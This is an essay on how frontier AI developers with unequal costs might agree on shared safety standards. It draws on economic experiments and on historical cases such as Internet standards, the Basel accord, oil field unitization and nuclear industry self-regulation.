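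*How norms can generate conflict* (Winter, Rauhut and Helbing, 2009) distinguishes two kinds of disagreement that can lead to such disputes. People may disagree about what a norm requires, or about how far it should restrain their self-interest. Even if A and B agreed that a fair burden meant equal costs rather than equal tests, they could still disagree about how much profit a developer should sacrifice to achieve it.

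Winter and colleagues looked for these conflicts in the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other can accept the proposal or reject it and leave both with nothing. The players had to say in advance how they would respond to each possible offer. Some acted selfishly, some favoured equal shares and some favoured equity, which ties a person's share to what they put in. A fourth type, whom the researchers called "cherry pickers", favoured whichever norm benefited them.

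Because A has the most testers, we can't tell from its support for equal testing duties whether it is a cherry picker. We could more easily believe that A was acting on principle if it also supported equal duties that burdened it more than they burdened its rivals.

### Can talking and rewards do better?

Groups can also encourage contributions without punishing anyone. In *Normative conflict and the limits of self-governance in heterogeneous populations*, Gangadharan, Nikiforakis and Villeval (2017) let players talk from time to time and reward one another. Groups of identical players reached the highest possible total earnings. Unequal groups did not, because the outcome with the highest total gave players unequal earnings, and some players cared about equality.

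In Reuben and Riedl's game with unequal benefits, a group can't have both equal earnings and the highest total. If everyone contributes 20 points, the member with the higher benefit earns 45 and the others earn 30 each. To equalise earnings, the others would have to contribute half as much as that member. At best, that member would contribute 20 and the others 10 each, and everyone would earn 30. Equality would therefore lower that member's earnings by 15 points without raising anyone else's. Talking can help a group find the outcome with the highest total, but some members may still dislike it.

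### Reaching a joint target

Sometimes contributions are useful only if their total reaches a threshold. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, studied this with 240 students in Magdeburg. Each group of six had ten rounds to put €120 into a shared account. Each player started with €40 and could contribute €0, €2 or €4 a round. If a group missed the target, its members had a 50% chance of losing all the money they had left.

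The computer decided the contributions in the first three rounds. In equal groups, everyone paid €2 a round. In unequal groups, half the players paid €4 a round and the other half paid nothing, which left "poor" players with €28 and "rich" players with €40. Both kinds of group then had €36 in the account and needed another €84, or €14 per player. In some groups, players could also make two non-binding announcements of how much they planned to contribute.

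| | Reached the target without pledges | Reached the target with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal groups | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

These numbers are small. Even if inequality made no difference, the equal groups would come out ahead by at least 5 to 2 about 17% of the time by chance. The evidence that pledges help unequal groups is somewhat stronger, but it is also not statistically significant by the usual standard.

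Rich and poor players faced a choice much like the one between standards X and Y. If everyone paid the remaining €14, a rich player would finish with €26, €6 more than they could expect if everyone stopped paying and took the 50% risk. A poor player would finish with €14, the same as they could expect from the gamble, so an equal payment gave them no reason to cooperate. If the rich paid €16 each and the poor €12, reaching the target would leave each rich player €4 better off than the gamble and each poor player €2 better off. If they paid €18 and €10, the rich would gain €2 each and the poor €4.

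The successful unequal groups favoured the poor even more than this. Counting the first three rounds, their rich and poor players each contributed about €20. In the groups that failed, the rich contributed €12.83 on average and the poor €18.17. Rich players in successful groups also gave more in the first round in which they had a choice, averaging €3.17 compared with €2.06 in the groups that failed. Their early generosity may have encouraged the others, or these groups may have had more cooperative members from the start.

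Afterwards, 90% of poor players but only 62% of rich ones agreed that the rich should have contributed more. The researchers had randomly assigned students to these roles less than an hour earlier, so the difference in their views of fairness probably came from the roles and not from the people who held them.

Other experiments with a target have found different effects of unequal wealth. Rapoport and Suleiman found in 1993 that it reduced contributions, but Croson and Marks found no significant effect in 2001. There is more support for the view that communication helps. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) found that communication improved results even in culturally mixed groups, although it had no effect on committed free riders. It mainly helped cooperative players keep contributing when their group had fallen behind.

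### Settling the rule in advance

A group might avoid some of these disputes by fixing a rule for sharing the burden before anyone contributes. Kesternich, Lange and Sturm (2014), in *The impact of burden sharing rules on the voluntary provision of public goods*, imposed different rules on 336 students in groups of four. Two members of each group got 0.7 from each token in the project, and the other two got 0.3. Under most of the rules, each member proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal became binding on everyone. This meant that nobody had to accept a higher minimum than they had proposed, though anyone could contribute more. In one version, the two types of member set separate minimums. Average earnings in the last five rounds were:

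| Rule | Members with the lower benefit | Members with the higher benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 22.7 | 25.1 |
| Equal contributions to a group total | 22.1 | 32.1 |
| Separate minimum for each type | 24.5 | 29.1 |
| Contributions that make payoffs as equal as possible | 28.5 | 31.3 |

Equal contributions helped only the members who already benefited more. The equal-payoff rule helped both types, and the higher-benefit members earned about as much as they did with equal contributions. They paid a larger share of the cost, but the group also produced more.

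Self-interest does not explain why the equal-contribution rule did so badly. If all four members contribute one more token, those with the lower benefit each gain 0.2 and those with the higher benefit each gain 1.8. Self-interested members would therefore all have proposed the maximum total of 80 tokens, but the binding minimum averaged only about 19. Kesternich and colleagues had predicted that some members with the lower benefit would propose less to avoid falling further behind. That explains at most part of the result, because members with the higher benefit also proposed much less than 80 on average.

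A similar problem could affect a uniform safety standard that needs every developer's consent. A developer that gained only slightly from the standard might insist on a weak version, even if a strong one would also benefit that developer.

### Voting on the rule

Unless a government imposes a rule on developers, they would first have to agree on one themselves. Gallier, Kesternich and Sturm (2017), in *Voting for Burden Sharing Rules in Public Goods Games*, tested whether unequal groups could do this. Their 363 students played in groups of three whose members started with 20, 30 and 40 units, and each unit contributed to a shared project paid every member 0.6. Some groups had a rule imposed on them or played without one. Another 60 groups had up to three rounds of voting to choose one of three rules. The table shows what each rule would require from each member if a group provided 45 units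 in total, and how the members voted. Each cell lists the poorest member first.

| Rule | Contributions | Final earnings | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal contributions | 15, 15, 15 | 32, 42, 52 | 9%, 12%, 50% |
| Contributions in proportion to starting money | 10, 15, 20 | 37, 42, 47 | 20%, 42%, 29% |
| Equal payoffs | 5, 15, 25 | 42, 42, 42 | 71%, 46%, 20% |

All three rules treat the members equally in some respect, and the poorest and richest members mostly voted for whichever one favoured them. Even so, 28 of 29 groups agreed on a rule when two votes were enough, but only 18 of 31 did when all three members had to agree.

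The richest members compromised when they needed everyone's consent. In the first round of these votes, 61% of them chose equal contributions. By the third round, only 24% did, and 57% chose proportional contributions. This was still short of the equal-payoff rule that most of the poorest members wanted. For A and B, a standard that tied duties to each developer's resources might be a similar compromise.

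A rule could also work better when the group had voted for it. Groups that voted for equal payoffs earned 51.1 on average, compared with 47.2 for groups that had the same rule imposed on them. The vote made no clear difference to earnings under the other two rules. Groups that failed to agree earned 36.5, less than the 44.0 earned by groups that had neither a vote nor a rule. Failing to agree may have made members less willing to cooperate, but Gallier and colleagues could not rule out that these groups had less cooperative members to begin with.

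In the last five rounds, groups that had voted still earned more on average than groups that had no rule and no vote (46.9 versus 41.8), even counting the voting groups that failed to agree.

The best rule varied between experiments. When Kesternich and colleagues imposed rules on players with different benefits, equal payoffs worked best. When Gallier and colleagues did so with players who had different starting money, proportional contributions produced the highest earnings. Reuben and Riedl's groups enforced equal contributions when nobody could give more than 20 points. Unequal groups seem to cooperate well under several rules, as long as the members accept the same one.

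### From students to AI developers

These experiments had three to six players interact for ten or more rounds, which is closer to the frontier AI industry than the simulations of large populations. In most other respects, the students' situation was less like the developers'.

The students earned about €11 to €15 on average in several of these experiments. Someone who spends a few cents to punish a free rider might not spend a tenth of their savings to do so. But an unfair burden would also cost more at higher stakes, so developers might punish either more or less than students did. Companies may also find cheap ways to punish one another, such as public criticism.

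Students in these games also knew one another's money and benefits, so they could not exaggerate their costs as developers might. This matters most for the equal-payoff rule, because equalising payoffs requires knowing each developer's costs and benefits, which is much harder than counting tests.

The players also got their advantages by chance, while a leading developer probably thinks it earned its lead. Gallier and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's ideas of a fair contribution depended on how the inequality arose. A developer that spent years building a testing staff might resist an equal-payoff rule more strongly than a student who happened to start with 40 units.

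Enforcement was also easier in the laboratory, because the computer made everyone pay the minimum in the experiments with burden-sharing rules. Their results therefore show how people choose a rule and how much they agree to contribute, but not whether they would keep their word. Tavoni and colleagues' players knew exactly how much they had to contribute to avoid a loss, whereas nobody knows how much testing or delay would make frontier AI safe. Tavoni and colleagues warn against applying their results too directly to climate change, where the danger is uncertain and much of the damage is gradual.

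Students do not seem to be the only people who favour the idea of fairness that suits them. Tavoni and colleagues note that researchers have found the same bias among professionals in climate negotiations, where the stakes are enormous. Developers negotiating a safety standard probably share it, and they may not notice it in themselves.

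## How have other standards with unequal costs fared?

Companies, farmers and governments have often had to agree on rules that cost some of them more than others, and they had much more at stake than the students did. Their experience with Internet standards, bank capital, shared oil fields, irrigation and industrial safety shows who tends to pay more, why they accept it, how others check that they comply, and whether the rule lasts.

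### Internet standards and commercial stakes

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards that let computers exchange data over the Internet. Anyone can submit a proposal to one of its committees. To become a standard, the proposal needs "rough consensus", which means support from well over half of the active participants, and the committee's chair decides whether it has that support. The IETF can't force anyone to use a standard, but a product that doesn't follow one may not work with other products. The problem is therefore much like the choice between X and Y.

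A company whose technology becomes the standard may collect royalties or reach the market first, while its competitors may have to redesign their products. Microsoft and AOL, for example, submitted rival proposals for an instant messaging standard while they were competing for that market.

The IETF's early members were mostly academic and government researchers. People from private companies made up about half of the participants in 1993 and over 80% by 2001. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) tested whether this change slowed agreement. He measured each committee's commercial involvement by the share of organisations on its mailing list that had .com or .net addresses.

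Committees with many companies might also have had harder technical problems, so Simcoe needed a comparison group. The IETF publishes some documents without endorsing them, such as experimental ideas and advice on using a standard. These documents go through the same committees and review, but nobody has to follow them, so companies have little reason to fight over them. If commercial involvement delayed standards but not these documents, conflict over the standards was the likely cause.

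Simcoe compared 773 standards with 393 unendorsed documents. Each extra percentage point of commercial involvement added an estimated 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the unendorsed documents. Commercial involvement rose by about 30 points, which implies a delay of nearly eight months. Standards took 774 days on average over the whole period.

The size of the effect is uncertain. When Simcoe compared only documents from the same committee, the estimate fell to 5.4 days per point. Committees may also have turned some controversial standards into unendorsed documents, which would hide part of the conflict. When Simcoe allowed for this by using the wording of each first draft to infer what its authors had intended, the estimate rose to 12.3 days but became less precise. The delays were longest for standards close to the user, such as those for applications, where innovation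 was fastest.

Some delay is useful, because the technology improves while a committee talks. In Simcoe's model, members wait too long only if they want different proposals to win and have no efficient way to compensate the losers. Suppose member A proposes standard X, which would give A a payoff of 4 and member B a payoff of 2 if adopted today. If they wait another round, each has an even chance of getting its own standard, and each expects a payoff of 2.8 after accounting for the delay. B will therefore accept X today if A gives it something worth 0.8. If A can pay in cash, A keeps 3.2 and they settle. But if A can offer only technical changes that lower its own payoff by twice as much as they raise B's, A would have to give up 1.6 and keep only 2.4. A then prefers to wait, and their combined expected payoff is 5.6 instead of the 6 they would have had with a cash payment.

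Standards bodies often discourage cash payments, partly because members fear antitrust lawsuits. Simcoe found some evidence that a lack of other concessions to trade also adds to delay. Proposals with an academic or non-profit author took about five months longer, again relative to unendorsed documents. Such authors usually work on only one or two standards, so they can't trade a concession on one for a favour on another. This estimate fell to three months and was no longer statistically significant when he compared documents within the same committee.

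The IETF established the Internet's basic protocols before most companies got involved, and those protocols remained fairly stable. Simcoe suggests this partly explains the Internet's success. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to write their first shared standards when the commercial stakes are already very high.

### The 1988 accord on bank capital

In 1988, bank regulators from the main financial centres agreed in Basel on a minimum level of capital, the funds that absorb a bank's losses. A bank's capital had to be at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones.

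This uniform standard had very unequal costs. If two banks each have $100 billion in risk-weighted assets, one with $7 billion in capital has to raise another $1 billion, and one with $3 billion has to raise $5 billion or lend less. Japanese banks had funded themselves cheaply and captured over a third of international lending during the 1980s, so their American competitors had an interest in a common minimum.

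The accord's two official aims, quoted in a Cato Institute paper, were to make the international banking system sounder and to reduce "an existing source of competitive inequality among international banks". Scholars disagree about whether the accord served a common interest or mainly moved costs from American banks to foreign ones.

The political scientist Ethan Kapstein emphasised regulators' common interest. After the debt crisis of the early 1980s, regulators wanted their banks to hold more capital, but a country that acted alone would put its own banks at a disadvantage. A common minimum let them act together. This account describes a prisoner's dilemma, although Kapstein also thought that American and British power helped bring other countries into the agreement.

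*Redistributive Cooperation* (Oatley and Nabors, 1998) argues that politicians sometimes propose international institutions to solve problems at home, and may intend them to take from one country and give to another. On this account, American politicians wanted stricter rules for their own banks but didn't want those banks to lose business to foreign ones, so they tried to make foreign banks bear similar costs. Oatley and Nabors add that other countries agreed only after the United States used its power in financial markets to eliminate the existing arrangement.

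Suppose a foreign regulator gets a payoff of 3 if every country keeps its own rules and 2 under the accord, so it refuses to sign. But if the United States can shut foreign banks out of its market unless they comply, refusing might be worth only 1. The regulator then signs even though it ends up worse off than before the negotiations, so its signature doesn't show that it gained from the accord.

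The pressure does not prove that the agreement left foreign banks worse off. As Krasner argued about telecommunications, a powerful country can also use threats to get the agreement it likes best when there are several that everyone prefers to none. Settling the question would require knowing how foreign banks would have done under the old rules, including how much more likely a banking crisis would have been. But if countries would not agree until they were threatened, their common interest was probably not enough by itself to produce an agreement.

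Observers can easily read redistribution into any costly rule. The 2012 blog post *Redistributive Cooperation, Redux* applied Oatley and Nabors's theory to later Basel proposals and predicted that they would hurt European banks. The news report it quotes named Barclays, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank as likely to be hit hardest. Goldman Sachs is American, so the list fits a rule aimed at large trading desks at least as well as one aimed at European banks.

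The Basel committee had no power to enforce the accord and left enforcement to national regulators. According to Ahdieh (2015), in *Coordination and Conflict*, the legal scholar Pierre-Hugues Verdier thought this was why the accord ultimately proved inadequate. Verdier also doubted that networks of regulators could handle unequal costs, because officials who negotiate about only one subject can't offer compensation in another. Ahdieh replied that such networks can still help when countries disagree about which standard to adopt, as long as the countries want to coordinate. The accord lasted long enough to become the starting point for its successors, but the committee proposed a replacement in 2001.

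### Why oil companies could not agree on shares

An oil field often lies under land leased by several companies. In the United States, oil belongs to whoever pumps it, so each company has a reason to drill quickly and drain its neighbours' oil. The companies then pay for unnecessary wells, and the underground pressure falls so fast that much of the oil stays trapped. They can avoid this through unitization, in which one company runs the whole field and they all share the revenue. A trade journal estimated in the 1940s that early unitization could recover two to five times as much oil from some fields.

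Oil companies with leases on the same field could all gain by letting one operator run it, but their negotiations usually failed. Libecap and Wiggins (1985), in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, traced the failure to disputes over each company's share. Shares were based on how much each lease was worth, and each company knew more about its own lease than the others did. The companies also had to fix the shares permanently, because once one operator ran the field, nobody could tell whose lease the oil had come from.

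Suppose that two companies could earn 100 in total by competing and 150 by unitizing. Before drilling, each expects to earn 50 by competing, so both would accept an equal split of 75 each. But suppose they drill before agreeing. Company A's engineers then conclude that it could earn 80 by competing, and company B's conclude that it could earn 75. They can't both be right, because competing would bring in only 100. But A won't accept less than 80 and B won't accept less than 75, which adds up to 155, more than unitizing would earn. Side payments don't solve this, because each company has a reason to say that its lease is the better one.

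In negotiations over the Prentice field in Texas, companies' estimates of porosity (how much of the rock is empty space that can hold oil) differed by 60 to 100%, which helped delay agreement for nine years. Companies at the Slaughter field, also in Texas, never agreed to run it as a single unit and divided it into 28 areas. They spent about $156 million sinking 427 wells along the boundaries just to stop oil from crossing.

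Libecap and Wiggins compared three places with different rules. Most of Wyoming's oil land belonged to the federal government, which encouraged companies to unitize before they found oil. The last two columns give the share of each state's production that came from fully unitized fields.

| | When companies usually negotiated | Consent needed | 1948 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Before finding oil | A majority | 58% | 82% |
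| Oklahoma | After developing the field | 63%, weighted by acreage | 9% | 38% |
| Texas | After developing the field | Everyone | 0% | 20% |

The federal government also extended the leases of companies that unitized and exempted them from a limit on how much land they could lease. But these benefits don't seem to explain Wyoming's success. They also applied to older federal fields, but where companies had already developed those fields, negotiations dragged on or broke down as they did in Texas. Wyoming's largest field, discovered in 1917, was not unitized until 1939. Agreement was easier for companies that negotiated early because nobody knew where the oil was, so they could divide revenue by acreage.

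Oklahoma's rule helped by letting a large majority overrule the rest. Of 261 fields sampled there, 134 had less than full approval. Under the Texas rule, any company that objected could have stayed out.

Small companies were more likely to hold out against unitization. A large company with leases all over a field would share in the overall gain, while a small one with a single rich lease cared mainly about its own share. Small companies also wanted to keep an advantage regulators gave small leaseholders, who could drill more wells per acre. They opposed laws that would have made unitization easier. Disagreement over shares can therefore block both a private agreement and the regulation meant to replace it.

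According to Weaver (1986), every oil-producing state except Texas had passed a unitization law by 1985. Weaver adds that Texas still achieved substantial unitization, so legal compulsion was not the only way to overcome the problem.

Like companies that have already drilled, frontier developers know something about which rules would hurt them. OpenAI knows how fast its pretraining loss is falling, and Anthropic knows how much its research depends on its newest models. Developers may find it easier to agree on rules for a method that none of them has mastered yet, because none would know whom the rules would hurt.

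### Duties in proportion to benefits

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems. *Governing the Commons* (1990) identifies features that long-lasting systems share. One is that the rules about what members contribute fit the rules about what they receive, and both suit local conditions.

Her examples include the *zanjeras*, irrigation societies in the northern Philippines. Each share gives a farmer land to cultivate and obliges them to supply labour and materials for the dam and canals. Someone with two shares gets twice as much land and owes twice as much work. The land is in several sections at different distances from the water, and each farmer has a plot in every section. In a dry year, the society can leave the farthest section without water, and everyone loses something.

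A simplified example shows why proportional duties are easier to sustain. Suppose ten farmers share a canal that needs 60 days of repairs a year. Eight of them have one hectare each and two have six each. Water for one hectare is worth five days of work to a farmer.

| | Equal duties | Duties in proportion to land |
|---|---|---|
| A small farmer works | 6 days | 3 days |
| A small farmer's net gain | −1 | 2 |
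| A large farmer works | 6 days | 18 days |
| A large farmer's net gain | 24 | 12 |

With equal duties, small farmers lose by taking part, so they have reason to leave. If all eight left, the two large farmers would each have to work 30 days for water worth 30 days of work, and would gain nothing. The large farmers are better off doing three times as much work under the proportional rule than keeping an equal rule that drives the others away.

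Libecap's work on oil and other resources supports the same conclusion. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Contracting and the Commons* compares it with Ostrom's and finds that both treat group characteristics, information problems and proportional shares as important for success. Their agreement makes the finding somewhat more credible because Ostrom studied mostly informal rules, while Libecap studied formal contracts. But Ostrom declined to call her principles necessary for a system to last. The communities she studied were also often small and stable, and neighbours could see who had done shared work such as repairing a canal.

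Simcoe later adapted her framework to standard-setting bodies in *Governing the Anticommons*. The principle of proportional duties is harder to apply to AI safety, because nobody can measure the benefits in hectares. Heavier duties might be justified for a developer with large profits, because it has more to lose if a disaster leads governments to shut down the industry. But most of the benefit of preventing a disaster goes to the public, which is not a party to the agreement.

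### A chemical industry programme without penalties

In December 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association started Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join.

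Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce pollution but did not specify by how much, so each company could choose its own targets and, with them, much of its cost. Companies assessed their own progress each year and sent the results to the association. When King and Lenox evaluated the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had not expelled any company for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason, because it restricts how far competitors can punish one another.

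Economists would expect companies to cheat in these conditions. A company could join for the reputation and do nothing, since outsiders could not easily tell it from a member that had made an effort. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Other scholars thought the programme could still work, because companies might shame laggards, adopt new values or learn better methods from one another.

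King and Lenox tested these predictions with public data on toxic emissions from 3,606 American chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Larger and better-known companies were more likely to be members, presumably because they had more to lose from the industry's bad name. But companies that polluted more than similar ones were also more likely to be members.

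Members improved no faster than non-members. They improved more slowly in the simplest comparison, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, so the evidence that the programme did harm is weak. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately, which would have made them look dirtier. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period. A trade association could have presented this as a success of the programme, but the improvement sped up after 1990 mainly among companies that had not joined.

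In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said that a modernised management system had replaced the programme's old codes and that a new security programme required outside verification. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes tend to rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance.

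### Nuclear operators with inspectors

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) says they did so on the recommendation of a panel appointed by President Carter. But in a meeting recorded by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, INPO's founders told the regulator that many of them had seen the need for such a body within two months of the accident. The companies may therefore have wanted one before anyone in government recommended it.

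The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends experienced plant operators to inspect every American nuclear plant. It also oversees training across the industry through a national academy, according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. Inspections presumably cost badly run plants the most, because those plants have the most to fix.

These plants had several reasons to accept the cost. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owners of all the reactors share the cost of a serious accident at any one of them. Synapse Energy Economics' *Financial Insecurity* reports that the total cover rose from $560 million to $9.3 billion. That is roughly $93 million for each of about 100 reactors, so a careful company could lose a great deal through another company's carelessness. Devanney, an advocate of nuclear power, calls the arrangement a "suicide pact" and says a plant outside INPO would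 find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

INPO could also turn to the government. King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case. They cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents and called the NRC a "gorilla in the closet".

The comparison suggests that inspections and penalties explain the different outcomes, but the two industries also differed in other ways. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, and government regulation reduced competition between them, so they could discuss their mistakes without losing customers to a rival. King and Lenox therefore propose only as a hypothesis that self-regulation needs penalties imposed by well-informed outsiders.

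The White House Accord leaves most of the standards to the companies, as Responsible Care does, and calls for outside checks, as INPO does. But nothing obliges the government to act if an auditor finds a problem.

### How AI development differs

These cases suggest that agreements can survive large differences in cost if each party still does better by staying in. The cases differ in what made staying in worthwhile:

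| Case | Who paid more | Why they accepted the rule | Who checked compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet standards | Companies whose technology lost | Their products had to work with others | Nobody needed to, since incompatible products often failed |
| Basel accord | Banks with little capital | Pressure from the United States, and perhaps a common interest | National regulators |
| Oil fields | Owners of leases worth more than their share | They agreed before drilling, or a majority overruled them | A single operator ran the field |
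| Irrigation | Farmers with more land | They received more water | Their neighbours |
| Responsible Care | Companies that took the codes seriously | They wanted a better reputation | The companies themselves |
| INPO | Badly run plants | Shared liability, insurance and the regulator | INPO's inspectors |

An AI safety standard would probably not enforce itself as an Internet standard does, because a model trained in breach of a pacing agreement would still work well, and customers might prefer it. Developers would need something closer to INPO, with inspectors and a penalty for failing an inspection. Responsible Care shows that an agreement can keep its members for years while having little effect, so the survival of an AI safety agreement would not prove that it worked.

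There are few frontier developers, which should make agreement and inspection easier, but five that agreed on a limit could not bind a sixth without a government's help. Oklahoma, by contrast, could force a reluctant company into a unit once owners of 63% of the acreage agreed.

AI also changes faster than these institutions usually work. It might take OpenAI only months to reach the kind of limit Pachocki proposed, while the average Internet standard took more than two years. A committee working at that speed could still be arguing over the limit long after developers had passed it. But rapid change may also make developers less certain who will be ahead when a rule takes effect, which would make them a little more like oil companies that had not yet drilled.

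Developers also disagree about how much harm they are trying to prevent. Nuclear and chemical companies had each seen a disaster that hurt their whole industry. The attack on Hugging Face worried Amodei, but the harm was not comparable to Bhopal's. Suppose a rule costs each developer 5, and a catastrophe would cost each of them 1,000. A developer that thinks the rule makes a catastrophe one percentage point less likely values it at 10 and accepts it, while one that thinks the reduction is 0.2 points values it at 2 and refuses. Both face the same costs and danger, but like the oil companies, they estimate the value of an agreement differently, and neither can easily prove the other wrong.

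Secrecy makes all of this harder. American law made chemical plants publish their emissions, which let King and Lenox show that Responsible Care's members were not improving faster than nonmembers. They noted that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI developers have no similar duty to publish how they train their models or how much AI speeds up their research. INPO's inspectors could spread good methods between nuclear plants, but an inspector who shared AI training methods might give away an advantage that a developer spent years building.

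Governments could still give AI developers a financial stake in one another's safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation, but that each developer has too little reason to prevent it. Trout proposes one specialised insurer for catastrophic risks, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it covers, who would then have a reason to want one another inspected. He does not expect developers to create this insurer on their own, and thinks governments would have to require the insurance. Trout works for an AI insurance company that might benefit from more demand for such cover, although it did not fund the research.

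## Should the rule be uniform, graded or paired with compensation?

Even developers with a financial stake in one another's safety would have to decide what each of them must do. They could apply the same rule to everyone, vary it with each developer's circumstances, or apply the same rule and compensate the developers it burdens most.

### The case for one number

In *Internalizing the Climate Externality*, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that countries should negotiate one minimum price on carbon emissions instead of a separate emissions limit for each country. Each country would charge its own polluters at least this price and keep the revenue.

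Part of Weitzman's argument is that one number is easier to agree on than many. If ten developers each need their own waiting period, they have to settle ten numbers, and each can argue that its circumstances call for a shorter wait. A shared waiting period leaves only one number to settle, and it looks fair. Weitzman linked this to Schelling's focal points, but called it a plausible conjecture that he could not prove.

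Negotiating a single number for everyone also changes what each party wants. Suppose a day of testing costs the developer that does it 1 unit and benefits each of four developers, including that one, by 0.4. A developer negotiating only its own duties loses 0.6 from each extra day, so it asks for as few as possible. If each extra day applies to all four, the developer gains 1.6 at a cost of 1, so it wants more days. Weitzman called this a "countervailing force" against self-interest. Supporters of a common carbon price describe the bargain as "I will if you will".

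Weitzman (2014), in *Can Negotiating a Uniform Carbon Price Help to Internalize the Global Warming Externality?*, modelled a majority vote on a uniform carbon price, with countries weighted by population. The vote sets a price close to the best one for the world if the median person's benefit from an extra cut in emissions is close to the average. If a few people have far more to gain than the rest, the median is below the average and the vote sets the price too low.

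Countries could instead agree on a formula for dividing total emissions and then negotiate only the total. Once the formula was fixed, each country would again have a reason to want a strict total. But they would first have to bargain over the formula, and each would want the largest share.

Weitzman admitted that there was no "airtight logic" in favour of a common price, and the argument for one fits AI less well than climate. A price lets those who can cut cheaply do most of the cutting. Suppose developer A can give up 20 units of research compute at a cost of $1 each, while each unit costs developer B $3. If each must give up 10 units, the total cost is $40. A charge of $2 per unit would lead A to give up all 20, at half the cost. A uniform waiting period or percentage cap does not let developers shift the cuts in this way.

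Countries that keep their carbon revenue also need little compensation. Suppose a country emits 100 tonnes and a price of $20 a tonne leads it to cut 10. Each tonne cut costs between nothing and $20, so the cuts cost about $100 in all. The country's polluters also pay $1,800 in charges on the remaining 90 tonnes, but this money goes to their own government. An AI developer would lose the money it paid in charges unless the government returned it.

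### An experiment with unequal players

Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, tested the argument with 500 participants in Munich. Groups of four could invest in a shared project. In the main experiment, the players differed in how much money they had and how much they gained from each unit invested. Total earnings were highest when the group invested 300 units. If each player invested 75, everyone gained, but by very different amounts:

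| | Starting money | Return from each unit anyone invested | Gain if everyone invested 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 200 | 0.4 | 45 |
| Player 2 | 120 | 0.4 | 45 |
| Player 3 | 100 | 0.8 | 165 |
| Player 4 | 80 | 0.6 | 105 |

Players first decided whether to join the negotiations, which lasted three minutes. In one version, each participant promised only their own investment. In another, participants had to agree unanimously on a tailored investment for each person. In the uniform version, each participant proposed a minimum for everyone, and the lowest proposal became the commitment. Players who stayed out could invest whatever they liked. In some groups, the computer enforced the commitments.

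The last three columns show average investment as a percentage of the best total:

| Type of commitment | Players joining, with enforcement | Investment with enforcement | Investment without enforcement | Investment by identical players, with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 83% | 45% | 34% | 41% |
| Tailored | 88% | 48% | 34% | 58% |
| Uniform | 82% | 83% | 52% | 57% |

The uniform commitment did better without enforcement than either of the other two did when enforced. Tailored commitments were ambitious when players agreed on them, averaging 87% of the best level, but only 43% of negotiations over them succeeded. Few players said afterwards that they had needed more time.

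When the players were identical, the tailored version did as well as the uniform one, because equal investments were the obvious choice. The uniform rule was therefore most useful when the players were unequal and had no obvious way to tailor their contributions.

This seems to conflict with Kesternich and colleagues' experiment, in which equal contributions helped only the members who already benefited more. One possible reason is that when everyone contributed one more unit, the least favoured players gained 0.2 in that experiment, compared with 0.6 in this one. If a player's return had been only 0.2 per unit, that player would have given up 1 and received 0.8 when all four contributed an extra unit. A self-interested player would then have proposed zero, and that proposal would have bound everyone.

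Schmidt and Ockenfels recognised this danger in climate talks among 192 countries. They suggested starting with a few willing countries and using rewards and trade penalties to bring in others later. They did not test simple graded rules, such as one duty for large players and another for small ones, so their results count against tailoring a commitment to each party but not necessarily against having two categories.

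### Equal wording, unequal burdens

*Cooperation in the Unbalanced Commons* (Parson and Zeckhauser, 1995) explains why differences between parties make simple sharing rules harder to choose. Identical countries can share the work equally, by population or by income and get the same result, but when countries differ, each method favours some of them.

Suppose A and B must pay $100 million a year for a shared testing laboratory. A has 80% of their combined revenue but only 40% of their research chips. A would pay $50 million under equal shares, $80 million in proportion to revenue and $40 million in proportion to chips. A would therefore prefer to split the cost by chips, and B by revenue.

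Even so, negotiators often choose a simple rule. Parson and Zeckhauser found that most environmental agreements used equal percentage cuts. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required a 50% cut in CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 1990, once a complete phase-out looked feasible, some ninety countries agreed to one with little difficulty. One European agreement on power plant emissions set a different duty for each country, but negotiating it took five years of twice-weekly meetings.

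A simple rule is also harder to weaken. If three developers agreed to cut their research in the ratio 1 to 1.32 to 1.73, each could keep asking for a slightly better number. Under equal cuts, a developer that asked for a smaller cut would need a reason that the others could not also use. The Montreal Protocol still made an exception for a CFC plant that the Soviet Union was building. The negotiators worded the exception generally, but only that plant met its four conditions.

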